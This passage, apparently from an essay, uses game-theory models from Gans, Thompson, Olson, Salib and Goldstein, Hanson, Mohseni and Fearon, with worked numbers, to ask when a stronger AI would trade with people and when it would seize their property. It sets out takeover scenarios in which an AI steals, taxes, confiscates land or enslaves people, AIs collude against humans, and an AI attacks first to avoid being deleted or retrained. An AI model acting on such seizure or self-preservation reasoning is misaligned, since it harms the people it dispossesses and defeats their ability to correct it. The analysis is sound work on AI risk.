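The ratio formula gives a rough estimate of how much protection an owner needs. Suppose the asset is again worth 100, any successful raid destroys 30 percent of it, and *m* equals 1. If the owner has guards worth *g* and the agent chooses the most profitable amount of force, a raid yields (√70 − √*g*)². Guards worth about 4.5 reduce this to 39, the same as the gain from buying at 60, so a modest outlay is enough to make the agent buy.

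But if each pound the agent spends on force achieves as much as ten pounds of the owner's, the owner needs to spend 45 on guards. Once the agent's force is about 13 times as cost-effective as the owner's, the guards cost as much as the owner would get by selling the asset.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

The owner in that example could spend any amount on guards without reducing his ability to produce. Usually the same people and materials can go into either production or fighting, and this can help the weaker side. Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders in a struggle often gain on richer ones, and explained that the poorer have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

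Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two parties that divide their resources between arms and production. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and a contest decides who gets it. A party that puts more into arms is more likely to win the pool but adds less to it.

Suppose two parties have 120 and 80 units of resources, are equally productive and face a contest in which *m* is 1. Each gives up the same amount of output for an extra unit of arms, and both are competing for their combined output. So both spend 50 on arms, which is 42 percent of the richer party's resources and 63 percent of the poorer's. That leaves a combined output of 100, of which each can expect to get 50. If neither had armed and each had kept its own output, they would have had 120 and 80, so conflict leaves the richer party worse off by 70 and the poorer by 30.

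When the parties start out more unequal, the result depends on how decisive an advantage in arms is. The next table shows the same model's results for parties that start with 180 and 20. The poorer party puts everything into arms in every row.

| *m* | Richer party's arms | Richer party's chance of winning | Richer party's expected output | Poorer party's expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 68% | 94 | 43 |
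| 2 | 45 | 83% | 113 | 22 |
| 4 | 38 | 93% | 132 | 10 |

In the first row, the poorer party ends up with more than twice what it could have produced in peace, while in the last row it ends up with half. This agrees with Hirshleifer's exception that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough.

A party that is better at production gives up more output by arming. Say two parties have 100 units each, one produces twice as much per unit, and *m* is 1. If their arms are equally effective, the more productive party has only a 41 percent chance of winning, because each unit it puts into arms would have produced twice as much output. If its arms are twice as effective, the chances are even. If they are eight times as effective, it wins two-thirds of the time.

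An agent that is better than others at everything has a comparative advantage in fighting only if its lead is larger there than in production. An AI that improved at designing medicines far faster than at overcoming guards would have a growing reason to leave the guards alone. If its ability to overcome guards improved far faster instead, it would have a growing reason to seize what they protect.

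Both results assume that the weaker side can arm itself effectively and that everything either side makes can be seized. If people had no useful weapons against an AI, having little to lose would not help them.

### A jungle where taking is free

Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) describes a "jungle" in which everybody knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything. An equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by someone weaker.

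If three people want three houses, the strongest takes his favourite, the second strongest takes whichever of the other two she prefers, and the weakest gets the last. This allocation is Pareto optimal, the sense in which economists call competitive markets efficient. A market would produce the same allocation if the three held gold in proportion to their strength and bid for the houses. Rubinstein presents this model, the jungle, partly as a rhetorical exercise, since an efficient market outcome may be no fairer than the initial distribution of wealth.

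The strongest person leaves two houses alone because he can use only one. Piccione and Rubinstein limit how much each person can consume, and point out that without that limit the strongest would take everything. They defend the limit because people can eat only so much, but admit that it doesn't fit the desire for ever more wealth.

A satisfied strong party can still do harm through indifference. When Piccione and Rubinstein add production to the jungle, they find that the strongest agent may use inputs that others need more. For example, if wood and peat would heat his house equally well, he may burn the wood that his neighbour needs for a roof.

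### Why Gans's AI may hold back

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) places an AI in this jungle. He first proves that if the AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything. As he says, the proof is trivial, because the jungle removes every obstacle to seizing. Seizing always succeeds, destroys nothing, uses no resources and brings no harmful retaliation, so the AI has no reason to buy anything, even at the lowest price.

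Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no strength and has to acquire it. For example, ten people, ranked by strength, might hold 10 units each. If becoming strong enough to rob the weakest *k* of them costs *k*²/2 units in total, each additional person costs less than the 10 units gained, and the tenth costs 9.5. The AI therefore robs all ten, spending 50 units to collect 100. If the total cost is *k*² instead, the sixth person would cost 11 units, so the AI stops after robbing five.

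The agent also has to take each step using only the resources it already has. If the first step requires any, it must first get them by trading with people or persuading them.

His main argument is that the AI might not take even a profitable path to power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires building one that specialises in accumulating it. That new AI would become stronger than its maker and have a different goal. A paperclip-making AI that built one would therefore face the same danger that people faced when they built the paperclip-making AI. The new AI would take its maker's resources, leaving it unable to make more paperclips.

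So the paperclip maker builds research assistants, which don't accumulate power, but doesn't build anything that could seize resources for it. Gans concludes that the paperclip maker would have to get everything by voluntary trade, and that its existence therefore couldn't make people worse off.

Gans argues that giving the new AI the goal of handing over whatever it seized would not protect the paperclip maker, because the new AI could never be certain that its job was done. It would have reason to stay switched on and keep gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. He finds it harder to dismiss the objection that an AI might improve itself without becoming a different agent. Such an AI would have no dangerous assistant to fear, and it would seize everything whenever gaining power took few enough resources. Gans leaves open whether this kind of self-improvement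 is possible, and Thompson assumes an AI strong enough to control any assistants it makes.

The argument also assumes that the paperclip maker would certainly lose control. If it could make 100 paperclips by trading, or 10,000 with a loyal assistant, it should risk using the assistant whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1 percent. Even an AI that only traded could leave some people worse off, just as the robots did with the landless worker in the farming example.

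### Treaties and battles over Native American land

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney studied land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, their theory is that the choice between raiding and trading depends on their relative costs. If fighting becomes cheaper, perhaps because one side has better weapons, more disputes should turn violent.

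The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. Warfare then became the usual way to settle disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change slightly later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next three decades.

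Reason links the change to the standing army the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, which gave them a reason to look for a peaceful solution. The army shifted much of the cost of fighting to other people. In the costly-force example, a settler who pays the full 30 for a raid gains 33 from it, less than the 39 he would gain by buying. If taxpayers cover 25 of the 30, he gains 58 and prefers the raid, although it costs the country as much as before.

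But if the change began around 1830, it began before the army existed. The frontier was also moving into the lands of other tribes, so counts by decade can't separate the army's effect from everything else that changed.

Force also affected the terms of the treaties. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concludes from the treaties that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land. The bargaining example predicts this when one side's force becomes cheaper. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion and Activism* (2020) also argues that relations between the government and Indigenous peoples were often coercive in peacetime.

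A government can protect property for some people while taking it from others. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) argues that economists who attribute American growth to abundant land and secure property rights have misunderstood it, because they say so little about the dispossession of Indigenous nations.

Cheaper force explains why the stronger side would demand more, but not why the two sides fought. Anderson and McChesney asked what could have caused more wars if both sides preferred to settle. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) describes the conventional view that when both sides know all the relevant facts, a bargain is better than costly fighting, as it would have been for the farmer and his neighbour. The wars may have started because each side misjudged the other's strength.

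Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss another reason for war, which applies even when nobody is mistaken. A war can change the balance of power for years, while a settlement may leave both sides paying for arms. Say two rivals share a pasture that yields 10 a year. Each spends 3 a year on arms to protect his half, which leaves him with 2. A war would destroy this year's yield, but the winner would then get all 10 each year and have no need for arms.

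With even odds, war would leave each rival 5 worse off this year, since he would lose 3 instead of gaining 2. In every later year, he would get 5 on average instead of 2. A rival who cared only about this year and the next would settle, while one who cared about three or more years would fight. Patience can therefore make a party more willing to fight when victory would secure the prize permanently.

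## What can keep a stronger party from taking everything

A patient party may also be less willing to fight if the prize is something the losers would have to keep producing. A raider who takes a farmer's whole harvest, including the seed, will find little to take the next year.

Thompson uses this idea in a series of models of an AI that gives human welfare no weight. In the first, people can punish the AI. He then removes that power, then their chance to escape, and finally the AI's own stake in their future. Each model treats humanity as a single player, so people never disagree about how to respond.

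### When people can punish theft

In the simplest model, the paperclip-making AI chooses between buying zinc and stealing it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a limit on the AI's electricity or the loss of a deposit it paid to guarantee good behaviour. The figures below are invented, but they follow Thompson's ranking of the outcomes.

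| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys | 20 | 20 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 50 | −40 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −30 | −25 |

With these figures, the AI buys the zinc because people would punish a theft. They would lose 25 by punishing it and 40 by doing nothing. If they would lose 60 by punishing it, the AI would steal the zinc.

The model supports ordinary exchange only with an AI that people can afford to punish. Even then, small thefts are hard to deter. If the AI takes zinc worth 10 at a time and each punishment costs people 25, they will ignore every theft, and after a hundred thefts they will have lost 1,000. Thompson thinks people may have to tolerate some such harm, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. They could do better by treating the hundred thefts as one offence.

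### Rivals to flee to

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. The game now repeats every year without end. Each year, the local AI can buy zinc, steal all of it or "skim" (steal only part). People can stay, try in vain to punish the AI or move some of their production to a rival's area. Thompson assumes that the rival would not take everything from them, and that they would never return to an AI that had robbed them. Moving still leaves them worse off than being skimmed, so they stay as long as the local AI only skims.

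Let *S* be what the AI gets if it takes everything at once, *T* what it gets each year from skimming, and *s* what it can still collect each year after people have fled. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. The AI values income a year from now at δ times the same income today.

Compared with skimming, taking everything gains the AI *S* − *T* this year and loses it *T* − *s* in every later year. In today's terms, those later losses add up to δ(*T* − *s*)/(1 − δ). So skimming is at least as good if

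δ(*T* − *s*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* − *T*,

which simplifies to

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, taking everything brings in 70 more this year and 20 less in each later year. The AI skims if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. That doesn't require much patience, since an investor who can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere values next year's money at about 91 percent of this year's.

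But the AI never buys anything in this model, because Thompson assumes that paying the market price would earn it less than the 10 a year it could still collect after people fled. Instead, it steals 30 a year from them, and they put up with it because moving would be worse. The model therefore supports the claim that people would keep most of what they make, but not the claim that they would be trading partners.

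Whether a threat to leave works also depends on the rival AIs. It would be worthless if every AI took as much as the local one, or if the AIs agreed not to accept each other's refugees. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but he assumes this instead of deriving it from competition between the AIs. People also can't take their mines with them, though they can take their skills and some of their machines.

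### The bandit who stays

When people have nowhere to go, they have no useful move left, and the AI chooses each year between buying, stealing everything and taxing. Thompson calls taxation "a kind of theft" because people in his model get nothing for it. The AI's reason not to steal everything is now that people who have lost everything produce much less afterwards. With the same figures as before, the AI again taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.78, and it never buys.

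The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits robbed them and left.

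Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. People who expect to be robbed this way produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can take a regular share instead. His subjects then have a reason to work and save, so he collects more than he could by plundering. He has what Olson calls an "encompassing interest" in the area, because he receives part of everything it produces. He can even benefit from providing public goods, such as peace and order.

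However, the same self-interest leads the ruler to set the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Suppose a country would produce 100 without taxes, and its output falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 50 percent, it produces 50, and the ruler and his subjects get 25 each. At 60 percent, it produces 40 and he collects only 24, so he stops at 50 percent.

Whether his subjects have gained depends on what they would have had without him. If roving bandits would have left them with 10, they are 15 better off. If they already had a government that kept order for a 10 percent tax, they would have produced 90 and kept 81, so he has made them 56 worse off. Olson judges the ruler favourably by comparing him with anarchy. An AI that took over a peaceful country could not claim credit for the order already there, although it might add something else, such as better medicine.

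The ruler in this example gets half of any extra output, so he will pay for a flood wall only if it adds at least twice its cost. Olson expects a democratic majority to do better because it also earns wages and profits, which high taxes reduce. The same would be true of an AI with a share in people's businesses. If it received a quarter of all income left after tax, the tax rate that brings it the most income would fall from 50 to 33 percent, and everyone else would keep an income of 33 instead of 25.

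Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But a rancher also slaughters his cattle when that is most profitable. Similarly, in Olson's theory, a ruler who expects to lose power soon will confiscate anything worth more than the taxes he could collect on it before he goes.

That weakens Thompson's argument that an AI would be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Its choice depends on how long it expects to keep control. An AI might value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's but see a 20 percent chance each year of losing its position. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so it takes everything. If the chance were 10 percent, the factor would be about 0.86, and it would tax. Rival AIs can therefore help people by giving them somewhere to go, but they can also make each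 AI less sure of keeping its territory and so more likely to take everything.

Thompson also warns against proposals to make AI systems safer by designing them to care only about the short term. In his model, an impatient AI that already has power over people is the most destructive kind. The designers hope that such an AI would be less likely to seek power in the first place, but his model doesn't test that.

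Thompson adds that an AI might gain by promising not to raise people's taxes, because they would produce more if they believed the promise. But no court could hold the AI to it, and promises from a party that is growing stronger are especially hard to believe.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument largely assumes the bandit behaves like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who didn't. An AI whose only goal was to acquire zinc would fit this assumption better than most dictators do.

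### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last model, the AI has only one chance to take what people own, perhaps because many other AIs are competing for it, so it no longer gains by leaving people something it could tax later. His solution comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century.

Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the Angolan coast to obtain ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns to the interior, where most villages were unprotected, and they could choose weak villages to attack and then escape to the coast. Boycotts work against a strong party that stays in one place if its weaker partners can leave. These villages could not move away from the mobile caravans, so a village that refused to deal with a violent caravan could still expect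 it to come back and rob them.

According to Leeson (2005), producers protected themselves by keeping very few goods that anyone could steal. A caravan that had come a long way at great expense would find almost nothing to plunder, but it could pay in advance for ivory or rubber that the villagers would collect later. The caravan's strength made this lending safer, because it could use force against villagers who didn't deliver. Villages also demanded tribute from visiting traders, which Leeson interprets as compensation for the risk of dealing with them.

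In Thompson's version, people move first. They can build up a large stock of zinc or produce only enough for themselves. The AI then steals, trades or ignores them. Say robbing a full store is worth 100 to the AI, trading 50, ignoring people 20 and robbing a nearly empty store 5. If people build up a stock, the AI steals it. If they don't, the AI can still trade by paying now for zinc they will produce later. Let β be its discount factor for the wait. It pays in advance if 50β is at least 20, so β must be at least 0.4. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone, and they stay at subsistence level.

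People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. But Thompson's payoffs don't include the effort of producing the zinc. If that effort were worse for people than losing what the AI could take from them, they would keep what the AI had given them and break their promise. The AI must also give them something it can't easily take back, such as food or medical treatment.

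In this model, exchange can happen without punishment, repeated dealings or goodwill. Thompson presents it as the worst of his cases for people, but he ranks selling on credit as better for them than being left alone with a full store. That ranking assumes they receive the market price. Suppose people would have 60 if there were no AI and 20 at subsistence level. They keep their stores empty only because they fear theft, so they would willingly accept a payment that left them with 30, even though this is 30 less than they would have if the AI had never existed.

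The African evidence also shows that keeping no goods in store does not protect villagers from raiders who want to capture them. Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, one of whom described caravans that lived by robbery as they passed through places where people had no guns. Slave trading also continued after Angola banned it in 1836. An AI's self-interest would not protect people's freedom either. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people, but he argues that a patient one would feed, treat and educate them if that raised their output, so its self-interest would protect them from pointless cruelty.

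### If the AI can use the land itself

After a full seizure, Thompson's AI collects less each year than it could have raised in taxes, which seems reasonable if it still relies on people to dig the zinc. But suppose it can work the land itself and earn 40 a year from it. Taking everything then brings in 100 this year and 40 in every later year, while taxing brings in 30 a year. Seizure yields more every year, so no degree of patience favours taxing. The formula gives the same answer, since δ × 60 can equal 70 only if δ is about 1.17, and δ can't be more than 1.

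| AI's yearly income after taking everything | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes 30 a year instead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | none |

Taxing people is better for the AI than taking their property only if they pay more in tax than the AI could earn by using the property without them. Thompson assumes they would, and appeals to comparative advantage. But as the example of the horse and the lorry showed, a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job and still produce less than the resources that support him could produce in another use. Olson, like Oppenheimer, observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because guarding a captive would use up more than the surplus he produced. Similarly, if people can't produce a surplus by the AI's standards, the AI has no tax base to protect.

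Fleeing no longer helps people keep their property either, because an AI that earns more from the land without them loses nothing when they leave, though they may save their lives and whatever they can carry. Payment in advance fails if the land is worth more to the AI than the zinc it could buy, because people can refuse to produce zinc but can't withhold land that already exists. Only the first model still protects their property. However valuable the land is, the AI gains nothing by stealing it if people can take it back and impose a penalty.

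Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only when the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. The land example shows another way to reach full confiscation, even when the AI is perfectly patient and people can leave. His models are most reassuring about an AI that needs people's work and least reassuring about one that needs only their property.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs neither. It would have little reason to steal, but it might pollute the environment or cause other harm as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more to prevent worse harm. But an AI that wanted nothing people could provide would have no reason to accept.

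### Contracts with AI

In Thompson's later models, people have no legal protection against the AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider how the law might give both sides a reason to keep the peace. They argue that present law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. Companies own their systems and can delete or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have the same reason. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

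| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a law against deleting AI systems would be enough. Such a law would only transfer value from people to the AI, so people would have a reason to repeal it.

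They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power. A court can enforce an agreement of that size, and both sides gain from it. Property rights matter because people trade little when someone stronger can seize the proceeds. They cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover loans from those in prison.

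In this model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, so both do better by trading than by attacking. Courts enforce the small deals. No court could punish an attack, but the prospect of future deals deters it.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only for very patient parties. With a discount factor of δ from one deal to the next, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth 3,000, and both sides would rather attack. The patience required depends on how often they trade. A party needs to value next year's income at only about 80 percent of today's if there is a deal every day, but at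 99.94 percent if there is one deal a year.

Contracts also don't remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade, so both sides may still attack even when trade is worth far more. For example, if future deals are worth 6,000 to each side, each should attack when it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Salib and Goldstein argue that law helps even if it can't bind anyone, because it gives both sides a shared expectation of what the other will do.

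There is evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. About twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite. This evidence supports the claim that gains from trade discourage fighting, but it concerns human groups, none of which could do all of the other's work for less. It can't show whether those gains would restrain a party that would gain more by replacing its partner.

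Salib and Goldstein limit their argument similarly. They apply it to AI systems of roughly human ability, within wide limits, for which a war with humanity would be risky. They exclude systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They add that even some superintelligent systems might not be that strong relative to people, because comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time. But the fixed prize of 5,000 leaves out what a winner could earn from the land it seized. If it could use what it captured to earn more than 3 in the time each deal takes, it would do better by attacking, however patient it was.

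### A law that everyone accepts

In *Prefer Law to Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, the American economist Robin Hanson thinks that people could live comfortably on income from their property even among robots far more capable than themselves, provided that the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves. He compares living with such robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so he doesn't much care whether the locals need his work or share his values, but he wants them to respect his property.

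Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that such a law should work because large societies already keep the peace among strangers who have little sympathy for one another. They do so mainly by making commitments and monitoring what others do. The post acknowledges that richer neighbours might outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. The proposal also does little for anyone who reaches this retirement without savings.

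Law protects people only if someone enforces it. People couldn't enforce it against robots much stronger than them, so the robots would have to. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why they might. In a large group where no member is stronger than the rest combined, everyone can gain from a general commitment to side with the victim of any attack. Anyone who wants to rob a weak member then has to win over a majority first, which is difficult because everyone he approaches has a reason to report him.

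If ten AIs each have a strength of 10 and people have a combined strength of 1, an AI that robs people on its own faces opponents with a strength of 91. Six AIs together could overpower everyone else, by 60 to 41. If people own 12 units of wealth in total, each of the six gains 2. But each then lives in a society where a majority has robbed a minority, and it might belong to the next minority. If each AI owns 100 units, joining the robbery is a net loss if it raises the AI's chance of losing everything by more than 2 percentage points. People's poverty helps to protect them here, because the AIs have much more to lose from a breakdown of the law than they could gain by robbing people.

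This protection weakens if the AIs can treat people as a special case. When everyone sees a sharp line between humans and machines, the machines can rob all the humans without any machine expecting to be next. The line also makes the robbery easier to organise, since each AI can guess which side the others will take. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring the line with many different kinds of machine, human-machine combinations, and friendships and trade between the groups. Hanson likewise wants people and robots to live side by side under the same institutions.

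Settlers had secure property rights while Native Americans were dispossessed, which gives the worry some support. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that hated minorities usually still fare much better than they would without any law, but describes this as an impression rather than the result of extensive research. Majorities may also hold back partly out of sympathy, which machines might not have.

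Even without a sharp line, the arrangement depends on power staying dispersed. Three AIs that together matched everyone else's strength could agree on a robbery far more easily than a million could. A single AI stronger than all the others combined wouldn't need anyone's agreement. One of Hanson's readers similarly replied that his law would have to include effective ways to stop power from becoming centralised.

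## What happens to exchange as the capability gap widens

The arrangements that protect people from a stronger party all depend on how much power each side has, and that balance will shift as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni built a mathematical model, so far published only as a preprint, to work out when exchange would keep benefiting people. His standard is mutualism, which in biology is a relationship between two species that leaves each better off than it would be without the other. By this standard, exchange benefits people if they are better off than they were before AI existed.

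### Dividing one resource

In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for land, energy, materials and anything else both can use. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. What people can do with their share depends on their productivity, *s*, which AI raises:

human payoff = 1 − *e*^(−*sx*).

Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 4, they need only a 0.25 share of the resources to match that payoff, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

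People also need a certain share of resources to keep their workforce, institutions and infrastructure going. Say this sustaining share is 0.1. If they get at least that much, the AI produces κ units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, where κ is its capability. If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ of that amount, where θ is its independence. When θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without people, and when θ is 1, they add nothing to its output.

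The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff. The weight on the human payoff, α, represents the AI's alignment. An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only in exchange for what they provide, while one with α = 1 values only the human payoff.

### When both sides can gain

Take an AI with α at 0. If it leaves people a share *x* that sustains their work, it produces κ(1 − *x*). With all the resources and no people, it would produce κθ. It therefore gains from having people around only if

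κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, or *x* < 1 − θ.

People gain only if *x* is above 0.25, and they can keep working only if it is at least 0.1. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − max(0.1, 0.25) = 0.75.

An AI that becomes a thousand times as capable produces a thousand times as much with people's help, but also a thousand times as much without it, so the ratio between the two stays the same. A very capable AI that still needs people to run its mines and chip factories could therefore be a better partner for them than a weaker one that needs nobody.

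| Independence, θ | Share at which the AI stops gaining | Human payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, people still add 15 percent to what the AI could produce at full productivity, which might be an enormous amount. But they need 25 percent of the resources to be as well off as before, so the AI would give up more than it gains by working with them. Comparative advantage may ensure that people contribute something, but it doesn't ensure that they contribute enough to make up for the resources they need. Competition among AIs for human partners doesn't remove this limit. Rival AIs would bid the human share up only to 1 − θ, because beyond that point the winner would be better off without the partnership.

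People have a second kind of leverage when the AI would lose something if bargaining failed. Let *c* be that loss, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. The AI will then accept human shares up to 1 − θ + *c*. At full independence, people can stay above their baseline only if *c* is more than 0.25. If they could destroy output worth 30, *c* would be 0.3 for an AI with a capability of 100, which is enough, but only 0.03 for an AI with a capability of 1,000. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests only on this threat as a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

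Much depends on what the AI is assumed to have if bargaining fails. Mohseni assumes it can use all the resources, including those people held, and he sets *c* at zero except when he studies this second kind of leverage. If secure property rights instead kept half the resources in human hands, a fully independent AI could produce only half as much without a deal. This has the same effect as a *c* of 0.5, and the AI would have reason to accept terms that kept people above their baseline. The limit of 0.75 therefore doesn't contradict Ricardo's theorem, because it applies to an AI that could use all the resources if bargaining failed, whereas neither of Ricardo's countries could seize the other's resources.

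### The price people actually get

Even if a share exists that would benefit both sides, they may agree on a different one. Suppose θ is 0.5, so the AI would gain from any deal that left people less than half the resources. Suppose also that people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, leaving them with 0.32. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer the sustaining share of 0.1. People would accept because this gives them a payoff of 0.33, slightly more than they would get by refusing. They end up with about half of what they had before AI, although the AI could produce only half as much without them.

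Mohseni measures how often this matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A share that would benefit both sides exists in 62 percent of them, but exchange leaves both better off in only 37 percent. In the rest of those cases where such a share exists, the AI's bargaining power pushes people below their baseline. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities. He also follows one imagined path on which an AI gradually becomes more capable and more independent. Exchange stops benefiting people when θ is about 0.34, long before θ reaches that example's limit of 0.67.

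Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent and gain bargaining power, that people will stand to lose more if bargaining fails, and that any loss they can inflict will shrink relative to the AI's output. The model doesn't predict that these changes will happen, but he gives reasons to expect some of them. An AI that could do all human work, with robots to run the supply chain for its own computing, would no longer depend on people. But he accepts that AI may continue to depend on people if new tasks for them keep appearing, and exchange could then go on protecting them.

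### How much the AI would have to care

If the AI no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them, they can stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Suppose θ is 1 and the AI has all the bargaining power. Moving a little more of the resources to people costs it (1 − α)κ for each unit moved, and gains it α times the extra human payoff. When people have exactly their needed share, that extra payoff is *s*/*e* per unit, or about 1.47 when *s* is 4. The AI will go beyond the needed share only if

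α > κ / (κ + 1.47).

The table gives the required α for different capabilities. In the last column, human productivity rises along with the AI's capability.

| AI's capability, κ | Required α if *s* stays at 4 | Required α if *s* equals κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.9985 | 0.73 |

At 0.87, the AI gives the human payoff about 7 times as much weight as its own output, and at 0.985 about 68 times as much. This ratio rises tenfold because an AI ten times as capable gives up ten times as much output for each unit of resources it leaves to people.

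These numbers depend on the units. If we multiplied every human payoff by 100, the same choices would correspond to an α of 0.06 at a capability of 10 and 0.40 at a capability of 100. The required α would still approach 1 as capability grew, reaching 0.985 at a capability of 10,000.

Giving the AI less bargaining power would help only a little. Mohseni proves a minimum α that holds however the two sides bargain. In this example, it is 0.80 at a capability of 10 and 0.975 at 100. The AI also has to care about people's actual welfare, not just a measure of it. If only half of the measure responds to how people are doing, an α of 0.99 works like one of 0.98, which is too low at a capability of 100.

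The last column shows what happens if AI instead makes people's resources more productive as fast as it makes its own. People then need a hundredth of the total by the time the AI's capability reaches 100, and the required α never rises. So the claim that an AI would need near-perfect alignment depends on two assumptions that Mohseni makes but doesn't prove: that the AI's goal is insatiable, and that its use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's.

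### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

If people can foresee that their bargaining position will get worse, they have a reason to act before it does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could agree to divide what fighting would destroy. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer some settlement to war, but one will later have a reason to break it.

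Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources that yield 10 a year, and both value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so the full stream of income is worth 100 today. A war would give everything to the winner and cost each side 10. People would have a 70 percent chance of winning now but only a 20 percent chance from next year on.

If people attack now, they can expect 70 − 10 = 60 and the AI can expect 30 − 10 = 20. An agreement to split the yearly income 6.5 to 3.5 would be worth 65 to people and 35 to the AI, so both prefer it to war. But next year the AI could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would no longer accept 35. The most it could credibly promise to leave people from then on is worth 30, or 27 in today's terms. Even if people also got the whole of this year's 10, peace would be worth only 37 to them, so they attack now for the expected 60.

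In this example, neither side misjudges the other's strength or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it fears a later attack. He cites German leaders in 1914, who worried that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and that Austria would have to give way. He doubts that this worry alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

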